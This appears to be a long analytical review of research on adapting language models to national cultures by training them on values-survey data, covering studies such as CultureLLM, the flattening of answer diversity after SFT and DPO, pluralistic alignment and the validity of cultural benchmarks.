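The prompt could state the person's country, ask the question and request a single number. For China, the response would be "1" if the project uses the most common answer and "3" if it rounds the average. For the United States, the two methods give "10" and "7", which are quite different statements about religion. The average also describes Americans poorly, because their answers cluster at 10, with a smaller group at 1. Using individual answers would preserve both groups, but using a single answer per country removes the disagreement from the training data.

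Whichever answer the project picks, the example teaches the model a number and doesn't show it what to say to an American who is thinking of leaving a church. Some projects try to get closer to ordinary use by building preference data from surveys. *PLURAL* (2026), for example, uses surveys to create synthetic examples for DPO.

### CultureLLM and its 50 questions

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) presented an early form of the method that later studies have built on. It used 50 WVS questions on seven topics, including migration, security and religion, to fine-tune a separate version of GPT-3.5 for each of nine cultures. It defined the cultures by language and averaged the answers of selected countries, so Jordan and Iraq represented all Arabs. The Arabic version learned to answer "Strongly agree" when asked whether men make better political leaders than women, while the American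 version learned to answer "Disagree".

To get more examples, the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase each question and swap in synonyms, then used a similarity score to discard versions whose meaning had changed too much. Fifty people rated the remaining versions' closeness to the originals at 4.6 out of 5. The filter was not perfect, since one of the paper's examples turns the goal of making one's parents proud into bringing them "vanity". All the training data was in English, and each model cost about $6 to fine-tune.

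The claimed gains were large for that price. On 59 sets of texts in the nine languages, the tuned models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5% on average, and did about as well as GPT-4. A single model trained on all nine cultures beat GPT-3.5 by about half as much.

However, the tests measured how well the models detected things like offensive language, hate speech and spam. Jordanians' opinions about God or migration seem unlikely to help a model recognize Arabic spam. The paper's examples suggest a simpler reason for the improvement. GPT-3.5 often replied that it could not judge a sentence without more context, while the tuned models gave a clear verdict. Training on short, definite answers would encourage clear verdicts regardless of what those answers were.

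Li and colleagues also compared the tuned models' answers to 65 open questions with GPT-3.5's, using Gemini Pro as the judge. The tuned models won in eight of the nine cultures, but the pattern of wins is again more consistent with directness than with cultural fit. The American version won 32 more comparisons than it lost, whereas the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish versions each had a margin of 14. If GPT-3.5 already leaned towards American attitudes, as other models do, cultural tuning should have helped the American version least. The Korean version had the largest margin, 40, although it had shown no clear improvement in the other tests.

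### Do the trained models differ by culture?

Testing each culture's model on the other cultures' texts is one way to separate these explanations. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, did this with CultureLLM's training data and tests. They trained adapters for ten cultures on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. If training on a culture's survey answers teaches a model that culture's values, the Korean adapter should do better than the Turkish adapter on Korean texts.

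A score called C-DIST summarizes the results. For each culture, it divides the score of that culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter achieved on the same texts. It then averages these ratios across cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 36% on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40%, the ratio for Korean is 0.9. The average is 1 if every culture's own adapter does best on its texts.

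The instruction-tuned Llama model scored only 0.76, so training on a culture's own survey answers was often not the best preparation for judging that culture's texts. Training on the WVS also lowered this model's average F1 score for detecting offensive language from 30.0% to 28.0%. The base Llama model improved from 23.8% to 27.2%, but part of this gain came from answering in the requested form, since its share of unusable answers fell from 20% to 15%.

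A high C-DIST score is harder to interpret than a low one. Ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1, because each would tie for the best result on every culture's texts. Qwen's 0.92 could mean that its adapters had learned ten distinct cultures, or that they had barely changed the model.

The researchers also tested factual knowledge with MMLU, which consists of exam questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics. The instruction-tuned Llama's average fell from 45.4% to 42.8%, and the base version's from 35.1% to 33.6%. They conclude that survey training interferes with knowledge. But the base model's scores ranged from 19.7% with the Turkish adapter to 48.7% with the Bengali one, and training on Turkish attitudes would not remove a model's knowledge of biology. Some adapters probably made the model worse at answering exam questions in the required format.

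Adilazuarda and colleagues then added two kinds of text to the survey data. One was Wikipedia articles about each culture's history and practices. The other was NormAd, a collection of social norms with examples of how they apply in everyday situations. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Training data | C-DIST | Offensive language | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WVS | 0.76 | 29.6% | 42.8% |
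| | WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2% | 49.0% |
| | WVS and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9% | 50.4% |
| | NormAd | 0.85 | 38.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | WVS | 0.81 | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| | WVS and Wikipedia | 0.80 | 37.3% | 47.1% |
| | WVS and NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WVS | 0.92 | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| | WVS and Wikipedia | 0.90 | 46.0% | 68.2% |
| | WVS and NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7% | 67.5% |

(The paper gives two figures for Llama's detection of offensive language after WVS training, 28.0% and 29.6%.)

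The paper says that Wikipedia and NormAd text both consistently made the cultures more distinct, but only NormAd did so for all three models, and only Llama gained much. Wikipedia slightly lowered the distinctness score for Gemma and Qwen, and combining all three sources lowered it further, to 0.73 and 0.86 respectively. For Llama, NormAd alone brought most of the improvement in detecting offensive language, so the survey added little there. Without the survey data, however, Llama's MMLU score collapsed, which the researchers attribute to the model no longer following instructions. The survey may have helped most by giving the model practice in writing short answers in a fixed form.

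### Training on simulated conversations

Two of the same researchers tried the reverse approach, training on behavior and using the survey only as a test. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, base their method on the idea that people pick up values by taking part in social life and working out what others intend. They generated the social life artificially:

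1. GPT-4 adapted social scenarios to each culture, for instance by moving a meeting from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou.
2. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B played the characters. Each had a private goal, and the instructions described the culture using country-level research on values.
3. GPT-4 filtered out conversations that were badly written or didn't fit the culture.
4. A model labeled the intention behind each turn, such as showing interest in a project while remaining humble towards a senior person, "as is expected in Chinese culture".
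5. Smaller models learned both to continue the conversations and to identify the intentions.

The researchers then had each model answer 44 WVS questions on social values and norms in the role of 1,000 real respondents from each of five countries: Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. They compared the model's distribution of answers with the real one using a measure called KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. They also counted how often the model gave the same answer as the person whose role it was playing. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, and they trained further copies of it on other material for comparison:

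| Training | KL divergence | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Single math questions | 0.590 | 32.9% |
| Conversations about math | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Simulated social conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Social conversations and intentions | 0.511 | 39.7% |

The math comparison shows how much a survey score can improve without any cultural content. Conversations about math reduced the distance almost two-thirds as much as social conversations alone did. The full method did much better than either, which suggests that explaining why people behave as they do helps more than only giving examples of the behavior.

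The gains for other models were smaller. KL divergence fell by about 0.04 for the two smallest Qwen models and by 0.02 or less for Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama, while Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse. Llama 3.1 8B also improved far more for Germany (0.18) than for China (0.05), even though a model with a Western lean would have more to correct for China.

The survey was not a fully independent test either. The role-play instructions drew on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries according to their answers to the WVS and a related European survey. The conversations therefore contained some indirect information about the answers the models later had to predict. Liu and colleagues also warn that conversations invented by a language model may contain stereotypes, and suggest using real ones.

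### A better fit for some groups and a worse fit for others

Surveys record respondents' sex, age and education, so researchers can check which groups the training helps. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided WVS respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 demographic profiles, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They had three models answer the question about God 100 times in the role of each profile. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which did not take part in that round of the survey.

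They compared the answers using Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance. It measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the ten-point scale, on average, to match the real distribution. Moving an answer from 9 to 10 counts as one step, and moving it from 1 to 10 counts as nine. Suppose a model always answers 7, while half of a group answers 7 and the other half 10. Half of the model's answers would have to move three steps, an average of 1.5 steps per answer. Dividing by the maximum of nine gives a distance of 0.17, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible.

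These were the average distances before any training:

| Profiles | Bielik 11B (Poland) | Gemma 3 12B (United States) | Qwen3 4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovak | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |

No model came closest to respondents from its home country, and Bielik and Gemma both came closest to the Chinese respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele don't take this as a sign that these models understand China, because more than half of the Chinese respondents gave the same answer, and such a distribution is easier to match than the wide spread of American answers. Their report that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every profile can't be right, because if it had done so for the Chinese profiles, its distance from the Chinese respondents would have been above 0.4.

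For training, the researchers chose the five profiles that each model matched worst. Bielik's were all American. They took 236 WVS questions unrelated to religion and used each group's most common answer as the response, which gave 1,180 training pairs. Training took under 14 minutes on one GPU. On the question about God, which was not in the training data, the average distance for the five groups fell by 16.8%, from 0.342 to 0.284.

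The researchers credit this to cultural patterns that carry over from one subject to another, but more likely the model learned to give higher numbers. If Bielik had learned how Americans think, the other 12 American profiles should have improved too, and half of them got worse. Before training, it had answered 5 about 90% of the time for one of the target groups, in which 37% of the real people had answered 10. Higher answers would bring the model closer to religious Americans' responses even if it had learned nothing about their religion.

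The effects on other countries support this explanation. The distance fell for 20 of the 23 Slovak profiles, whose average answer is close to the American one. It rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese profiles, by 50% on average. After training, the five profiles that Bielik matched worst were all Chinese, and four of them were groups over 65. The worst was Chinese men over 65 with little education, whom Bielik had matched fairly well before training. Their distance rose to 0.439, larger than for any American group before training.

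Czolgowski and Iyasele say that training "redistributes" bias, meaning that it reduced the error for some groups while increasing it for others. Based on their figures, Bielik's average distance across all 63 profiles rose slightly, from about 0.23 to 0.245. After Qwen was trained on 1,003 pairs from five groups of Chinese men, its distance from those same groups rose by 13.9% on average, while its answers for Americans improved.

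A country that adapts a model for its own citizens may not care if the model gets worse at imitating foreigners. The mixed results for the other Americans are more worrying, because they suggest that adapting a model to one group can also make it worse at imitating other groups in the same country. All of these results come from a single question, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that the way researchers prompt a model can change how closely it appears to match a population.

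### From survey answers to advice

Training on survey data assumes that the values people state predict how they would act. Li and colleagues justify their use of the WVS by citing a 1981 chapter on the link between attitudes and behavior, co-written by the psychologist Russell Fazio. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite the same chapter as evidence that the two often differ. Newer evidence suggests a moderate link. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that people and language models state with the values behind their choices in everyday scenarios, and found a correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turned WVS questions into dilemmas, such as a decision about religion in the workplace, and found that direct answers to the questions predicted choices in the dilemmas for most of the values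 it covered.

A correlation doesn't show that changing a model's survey answers will change its choices. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this by experiment in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They used 594 statements about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity, rather than a national survey, and asked three models to rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated them. The researchers then trained copies of each model to give one of the values the lowest rating while keeping their usual ratings for the rest. They also trained a control copy on the same questions with its ratings unchanged, to rule out the effect of practice with surveys alone.

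The training worked on the survey itself. Ratings of new statements about the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and ratings for other values changed much less.

The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One writer had refused to lend money to a struggling friend for fear of getting back into debt. A model that cares less about security should be readier to blame the writer. The measure adds the probability gained by the expected verdict to the probability lost by the opposite one, so moving 10 percentage points from one to the other counts as 20. A neutral verdict counts for half. These are some of the results:

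| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Average of seven values | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

So training on only survey ratings can change a model's moral judgments about situations that the survey did not cover. The average effect was modest, though, and varied greatly between models. DPO on pairs of opposing statements had almost no effect on two of the models and moved Llama slightly in the wrong direction.

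The failure on conformity matters for localization because developers often want to adjust a model's deference to elders, rules and custom. Nie and colleagues traced the failure partly to wording. Most of their conformity statements were about following or respecting rules, while the statements for other values described things a person actively does. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements in more active terms, the effect turned positive for all three models, at 2.0 to 3.6. Rewriting the statements for three other values in less active terms weakened their effect. A survey item that measures a population's attitudes well can therefore still be poor training material.

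Raising a value also had less effect than lowering it, probably because the models already rated most values highly. A country that wants a model to give more weight to tradition or family would need to raise those values, which is the change that had less effect. Nie and colleagues tested verdicts and choices in a text game, but left open whether the changes extend to written advice or conversation.

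Training on what someone would say may generalize better than training on ratings. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on the reactions of a person talking with a counselor. The underlying belief persisted at 44% to 88% of its original strength when the models played other roles, and it affected their choices in unrelated tasks. Stating the belief in the prompt also shifted the models' choices, so training is not always necessary.

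In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) left the models' weights unchanged and searched for a short string of numbers to place before the user's text that would bring a model's answers to a 24-question values survey closest to a country's published scores. For most combinations of model and country, a panel of LLM judges found the resulting written answers to other questions more culturally appropriate than the original model's. But choosing by survey fit alone would have selected the setting that the judges rated lowest of the 15 tried for China. It scored 10 out of 100, where 50 would mean no better or worse than the original model, while the other 14 scored between 62 and 80.

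## Does survey training reproduce a population or only its majority?

A national survey records both the most common answer to a question and how much people disagree, but a model trained on it may learn only the most common answer. Suppose 10% of people answer 1 to a five-point question, 20% answer 2, 40% answer 3, 20% answer 4 and 10% answer 5. Three models simulate these people's answers. The first always answers 3, the second draws its answers at random in the same proportions as the people, and the third answers 2 half the time and 4 the other half.

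| Measure | Always 3 | Same proportions as people | Half 2, half 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 26% | 20% |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dispersion retention | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |

Accuracy is how often the model gives the same answer as the person it is simulating. The second model reproduces the population's distribution of answers exactly, but it matches a given person's answer only 26% of the time (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A developer who chooses models by accuracy will prefer the one that always answers 3.

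Wasserstein distance, measured here in steps on the scale, shows the problem. To match the population, the first model would have to move 20% of its answers by two steps and 40% by one step, an average of 0.8 steps across all answers. Dispersion retention is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. It has to be read alongside the distance, because the third model keeps most of the spread but never gives people's most common answer.

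The first two models could be the same network used in two ways. A language model gives every possible answer a probability. A model that had learned the proportions exactly could sample from them, or it could always give the most probable answer, which is called greedy decoding. Two studies from September 2026 found that survey training flattens disagreement, and both used greedy decoding for their main results.

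### More accurate answers with less spread

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested models on 10,000 answers from 12 countries to six WVS questions. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, religion and how traditional and trusting the person was. The model had to give that person's answer as a number.

Ziaei tracked Llama 3.1 70B through the training that turned it into Tulu 3, an openly documented assistant. Ziaei then trained Tulu further on 100,000 preference pairs from 15 other WVS questions. In each pair, the chosen answer was the respondent's own and the rejected one was a different answer from someone else.

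| Stage | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Retention, all countries | Retention, five Western countries | Retention, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO, then DPO on the WVS | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

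The variety of answers fell most after general instruction tuning, before any survey training. Part of that drop may be due to the prompt, because the base model has no chat format and received a plain text version. The base model's answers were also more varied than people's, so some of the lost variety was probably noise.

Survey training then raised accuracy by eight points and made the model's answers even less varied. The answers still came closer to the real distributions overall, with the Wasserstein distance falling from 0.69 to 0.55. The accuracy gain is less impressive compared with giving every respondent their country's most common answer, which would have been right 63.2% of the time. However, that baseline has an advantage because it is calculated from the test answers themselves.

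Countries varied widely around this average. The survey-trained model kept 0.70 to 0.87 of the spread in the Western countries, but only 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. Yet it was more accurate for Nigerians (60.9%) than for Americans (53.1%), so accuracy alone would suggest that it represented Nigerians better. Britain's 0.87 is somewhat inflated because it leaves out one of the six questions, which interviewers there did not ask and on which the model showed no spread in any country.

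That question was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The model answered 1, or never, for all 1,544 respondents. People's actual answers averaged 3.44 out of 10 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also showed no variation in its answers to this question.

A model that makes one best guess per profile inevitably loses some of the spread in answers, because people who fit the same profile disagree. Ziaei estimated that a model that gave the average answer for each profile would retain 0.31 of the spread. For Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model retained less than the corresponding estimate for each country, and Ziaei concludes that it missed differences that the profiles should have revealed. This is plausible, but training a model to match exact answers favors the most common answer over the average. If every Nigerian profile had the same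 most common answer, even a model that guessed as well as possible would show no spread.

### What failed to bring the spread back

Ziaei raised the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1, so that the survey-trained model sampled from its own probabilities. Only 3.7% of the answers changed, and retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Sampling would have changed more answers if the model had still spread its probabilities over a range of them, so they had evidently become concentrated on single answers.

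The training method makes this likely. The formula of Slocum and colleagues shows that DPO exaggerates majorities. The effect is stronger here because Ziaei set β at 0.05, half the value used for ArabPref.

Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Rewarding correct answers changed almost nothing. A second reward scored each answer by how many people in the country had given it, relative to the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 38.4% to 47.5% but lowered retention to 0.21.

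This second reward was meant to reflect the distribution, but it favors the majority. In the five-point example, an answer of 3 would earn 1, an answer of 2 or 4 would earn 0.5, and an answer of 1 or 5 would earn 0.25. Always answering 3 would therefore earn 1, while answering in the same proportions as the population would earn only 0.65 on average. The failure is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning with a better reward, such as one that scores a whole batch of answers against the population.

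Ziaei got a small improvement by sending a random 5% of the questions to the untrained Qwen model and the rest to the survey-trained Tulu. Retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. The Wasserstein distance fell slightly, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 points. Mixing in a weaker model adds variety, but much of it may not reflect how Nigerians differ from one another.

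Asking for the distribution restored more of the variation. When Ziaei had GPT-4o give a probability for each answer and then sampled from those probabilities, retention on the question about wife-beating rose from 0 to 1.02. Overall, however, the answers became too varied, with a retention of 1.34. Accuracy fell by 12 points, but some loss is expected when a model represents disagreement, as the drop from 40% to 26% in the example shows.

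### Aligned but flattened

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar pattern with SFT. They fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on about 24,000 WVS answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as other respondents from the same countries. An alignment score measured how close each answer was to the real person's, with partial credit for near misses. A diversity score measured how much a model's answers differed between profiles from different countries.

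Alignment rose for every model, by up to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity started between 17.5 and 31.2 and fell below 11, compared with 37.9 for people.

The diversity score counts disagreement between individuals as well as differences between cultures, so this result does not necessarily show a loss of cultural differences. If two countries both had the distribution in the five-point example, two people drawn from them would differ by 1.2 steps on average, which gives a diversity score of 30. A model that always answered 3 for both countries would score 0, even though the countries do not differ. The human score of 37.9 may therefore come more from disagreement between individuals than from differences between countries.

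Zhang and colleagues argue that the models became more aligned by converging on majority answers. On average, people gave 3.61 different answers to a question. The models gave 2.06 to 2.66 before training, and 1.06 to 1.65 after training on all 14 countries. The share of the models' answers that matched the most common human answer rose from about 40% to between 48% and 58%, and five of the six models exceeded the human share of 50%.

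These figures are strong evidence that the models give uniform answers, but weaker evidence that they follow the majority. A model that always followed the majority would choose the most common human answer every time. Gemma 2, for example, gave almost every profile the same answer to a given question, but that answer was the most common human choice less than half of the time.

The individual questions also show this flattening, and the uniform answer it produces can be one that few people hold. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all of the trained models answered "not very much" for every respondent. On the published percentages, "somewhat" would have been closer to people's answers on average, although the researchers suggest that "not very much" was a safe middle choice because it sits next to other popular answers.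 On attendance at religious services, a version of Qwen3 trained without American and Australian answers mostly gave a reply that only 6% of people had chosen.

Removing the American and Australian data did not help the least represented either. For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, ordinary survey training raised alignment in three models and lowered it in the other three. Training without those two countries' data lowered alignment in all six.

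The researchers hypothesise that the flattening occurs because neural networks tend towards simple, "low-rank" solutions. A low-rank change uses only a few independent directions, so fine-tuning would have little capacity to store many separate cultural profiles, and dominant values would displace the others. As evidence, they recorded which neurons responded most strongly to the survey questions. In most cases, fewer than a tenth of the neurons that were most active before training were still among the most active afterwards, and the models did not compensate by using a wider range of new ones. This shows that the networks were processing the questions differently, but not that limited capacity caused the flattening.

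### Is the disagreement lost or only hidden?

A third study from the same month reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on answers to the WVS and two American surveys. They read the probability that each model gave to every option instead of collecting one answer per prompt.

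They then divided how often two of a model's answers would match by how often two people from the same demographic group gave the same answer. In the five-point example, two people agree 26% of the time, while the answers of a model that always picks 3 match 100% of the time, so the ratio is 3.8. Before training, the typical ratio on the WVS was between 2.0 and 2.9 for three of the models and close to 1 for the fourth. After about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio for every model on every survey was between 0.9 and 1.1. With the full data, the models' probabilities also moved much closer to the actual shares of people choosing each answer, so training had not just added random variety.

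A smaller data set could make this worse. On one American survey, a model that started with the right amount of variety reached a ratio of 2.22 early in training before recovering.

Greedy decoding probably explains much of the conflict with *Aligned but Flattened*. SFT trains a model to assign each answer the probability with which people give it. Greedy decoding takes only the most probable answer, so it discards this distribution even if the model has learned it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues had far more than 3,000 training examples, chosen to be varied, but they tested only with greedy decoding. The results of Skobelev and colleagues also count against the low-rank hypothesis, because their models learned the spread of answers even though they were trained with LoRA, which restricts weight changes to a low-rank form.

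Greedy decoding can't explain Ziaei's DPO results, since sampling did not restore the spread. Skobelev and colleagues point out that preference training may optimize for a distribution other than the human one, in which case more data would not close the gap. The choice between SFT and DPO may therefore matter a great deal for a project meant to preserve disagreement. Nobody has yet settled this by training the same model both ways and sampling from both versions.

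Ziaei's test was also harder because it used new questions, while Skobelev and colleagues tested questions that the models had seen in training, including with new respondents. Answers to new questions are harder to predict because Kenyans may be divided over one subject but largely agree on another.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, found that new questions are harder for models than familiar ones. They trained seven models directly on the percentage of people in each country who had chosen each WVS answer. Training raised the average similarity score of one version of Llama 3 8B from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.88 or more for new countries on familiar questions, but about 0.78 on new questions. A wider range of training questions may help. Suh, Jahanparast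 and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,362 questions and reduced the gap between models and people by up to 46%. The gap also shrank on surveys absent from the training data.

Much of what these models learn is how people in general divide over survey questions, rather than how people in a particular country do. When Cao and colleagues put a randomly chosen country in the prompt, the Llama model still scored 0.79, keeping more than four-fifths of the improvement. All of the models, trained or not, also made countries look more alike than they are.

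### Should a national model speak for the majority?

These studies have a model play survey respondents. A chatbot usually isn't told who is asking, and it replies in sentences instead of numbers. A model with narrow survey answers might still explain a national disagreement well if a user asked about it, and one whose answers perfectly match the population's spread might present only one side in each conversation. Cao and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether survey training makes a general-purpose model less biased.

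Researchers also disagree about what a national model should aim for. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) say that a nationally aligned model should reflect the nation's general opinions. For *KorNAT*, a South Korean test that passed a government-commissioned quality review, they surveyed 6,174 Koreans on 4,000 questions about current social issues. A model's score on each question is the share of people who chose the same answer, so a model scores highest by always giving the most common one. In the five-point example, the model that always answers 3 would score 0.40 and the faithful one 0.26.

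There is a practical case for reproducing the majority view. A model that gives one reply will please more people by giving the most popular one. Lee and colleagues showed Koreans two models' answers and reasoning for 100 questions. On 94 of them, more than half preferred those of the model with the better score. A government can also defend a known majority position more easily than one that an American company chose.

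Many questions have no majority answer. Always giving the most common answer would score only 0.45 on KorNAT, so on average fewer than half of the respondents chose it. Combining "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", raises the score to 0.63, which still leaves more than a third of people outside the largest group. Lee and colleagues also offer a second version of the score, which counts "neutral" as the right answer whenever neither side exceeds 50%. Google's PaLM 2 did best on the first version, while HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, did best on the second. A ministry that wanted the most "Korean" model would first have to decide whether the model should take the more popular side or stay neutral when neither side has a majority.

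The opposing view is that disagreement is part of what a model should represent. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training a model to settle on one answer risks favoring some perspectives and excluding others. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm and still miss deep divisions within it. They separate three aims, which would lead to different replies if a user asked whether divorce is acceptable:

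- Overton pluralism sets out the main positions that people hold, in a single reply.
- Steerable pluralism answers from a perspective that the user or operator has specified, such as that of a particular religious community.
- Distributional pluralism gives each position as often as people in the population hold it.

Dispersion retention and Wasserstein distance suit the last of these aims. That aim makes sense for simulating a survey but not for giving advice, because two people in the same situation would get different answers by chance. A researcher also needs to know that many Kenyans don't answer "never" to the question about wife-beating, and a model that omits this is misleading. But an assistant for Kenya that reproduced the spread of answers would sometimes tell users that such violence can be justified. An institution therefore has to decide whether its model should endorse a view,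 even when a survey shows that the view is common.

A model can match national percentages and still be wrong about groups within the country. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other support a policy. A model that reversed the groups would still get the national figure of 50% right. Where people mostly agree, it is not a fault for a model to give a uniform answer. Nearly 90% of Ziaei's respondents gave the same answer about the importance of family, so little is lost if a model always gives that answer.

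For contested questions, describing the main positions seems the best fit for a public assistant, because it doesn't hide minority views or leave the reply to chance. Testing this requires checking that replies include the views people hold and leave out views nobody holds, which a survey match doesn't show. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found four that tested this kind of pluralism against people's views, none of which compared countries.

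## How are the results checked, and do the checks measure values?

Developers mostly use four kinds of check to find out whether local training has worked. Suppose a woman in Amman asks a model whether she should take a job in another city that her parents oppose. In a multiple-choice test, the model would pick which of several reactions is customary in Jordan. In a survey, it would rate how strongly it agrees that making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. In the other two checks, the advice itself is assessed, either by an LLM judge that grades it or by native speakers who compare it with another model's advice, ideally without knowing which model wrote which.

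| Check | Knowledge | Tone | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Whether the model recognizes the customary answer | Not tested | Hardly tested, since a model can recognize a custom and still advise against it |
| Survey questions | Whether it knows how people answer, if the prompt asks it to play one of them | Not tested | Which attitudes it states in that format |
| LLM judge | Part of the grade | Part of the grade, often along with length | Part of the grade, as the judge understands them |
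| Blind rating by native speakers | Part of the rating | Part of the rating, and easier for them to hear | Part of the rating, by the standards of those raters |

### Picking an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, and many of the results for Arabic models come from these or from true-or-false tests like ACVA. But the questions can contain foreign assumptions. In *Towards Inclusive Arabic LLMs* (Nacar, Sibaee and colleagues, 2025), eleven experts reviewed over 2,500 questions from an Arabic version of MMLU and found significant mismatches with Arab culture, particularly on religion and morality.

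A score can also depend on clues in how the answer options are worded. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* describes an attempt to remove them. The researchers turned 3,471 questions from ArabCulture into short conversations, each in standard Arabic and in the dialect of one of 13 countries. An OpenAI model wrote the first drafts. Then 26 native speakers, two per country, revised the drafts, translated them into their own dialects and checked one another's work, all without AI. In one conversation, a man at an Emirati wedding carries an incense burner among the guests, and the right answer depends on the fact that he is perfuming them as an honor. In early versions, the right option was sometimes longer than the others or began with a telltale phrase, so the annotators rewrote all three options to match.

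GPT-5 picked the right reply 94.3% of the time in standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect. Smaller models did worse, and most scored a few points lower in dialect than in standard Arabic. ALLaM 7B scored only 41.8% in standard Arabic, where guessing would give 33.3%. The Jais team had measured 77.7% for a 7B ALLaM on the original questions. The missing clues, the longer text, the English instructions and the scoring method may each explain part of that drop. Naming the country and region raised the first Fanar model's score from 39.1% to 61.8%, so it must have had some knowledge that it was not using.

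Writing in dialect was harder than choosing a reply. According to MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026), a judge model gave GPT-5's continuations of the conversations 0.956 for quality, but an automatic dialect identifier matched them to the right country only 45% of the time. It never did so for the Emirates, Libya, Sudan or Yemen, which raises doubts about the identifier as well, since it may rarely assign those labels to any text. Running it on the native speakers' own dialogues would test this.

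The dialect gap is a gap in tone rather than values, since a model could write perfect Emirati Arabic and still give advice that no Emirati would give. The closest parallel for values is Arif and colleagues' birthday present example, in which models picked the local custom more often than they recommended it.

### Survey answers depend on the format

Survey questions come closer to values because they ask for an attitude instead of a fact. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind their use:

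- Stability: a model's apparent values stay the same when only the format of the question changes.
- Extrapolability: agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country.

For the first, they gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international surveys, changing only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. In one version of a question about religion, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and in another the scale was reversed. A model that tends to pick low numbers would look devout in the first version and secular in the second. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of real countries' answers.

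The researchers also had the models rate cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as a long-term or a short-term outlook. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term letters by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, while changing the number of points on the rating scale never had an effect above 0.09. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach had one of the larger effects. The hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to prefer some letters to others, although Khan and colleagues treat the role as a trivial detail.

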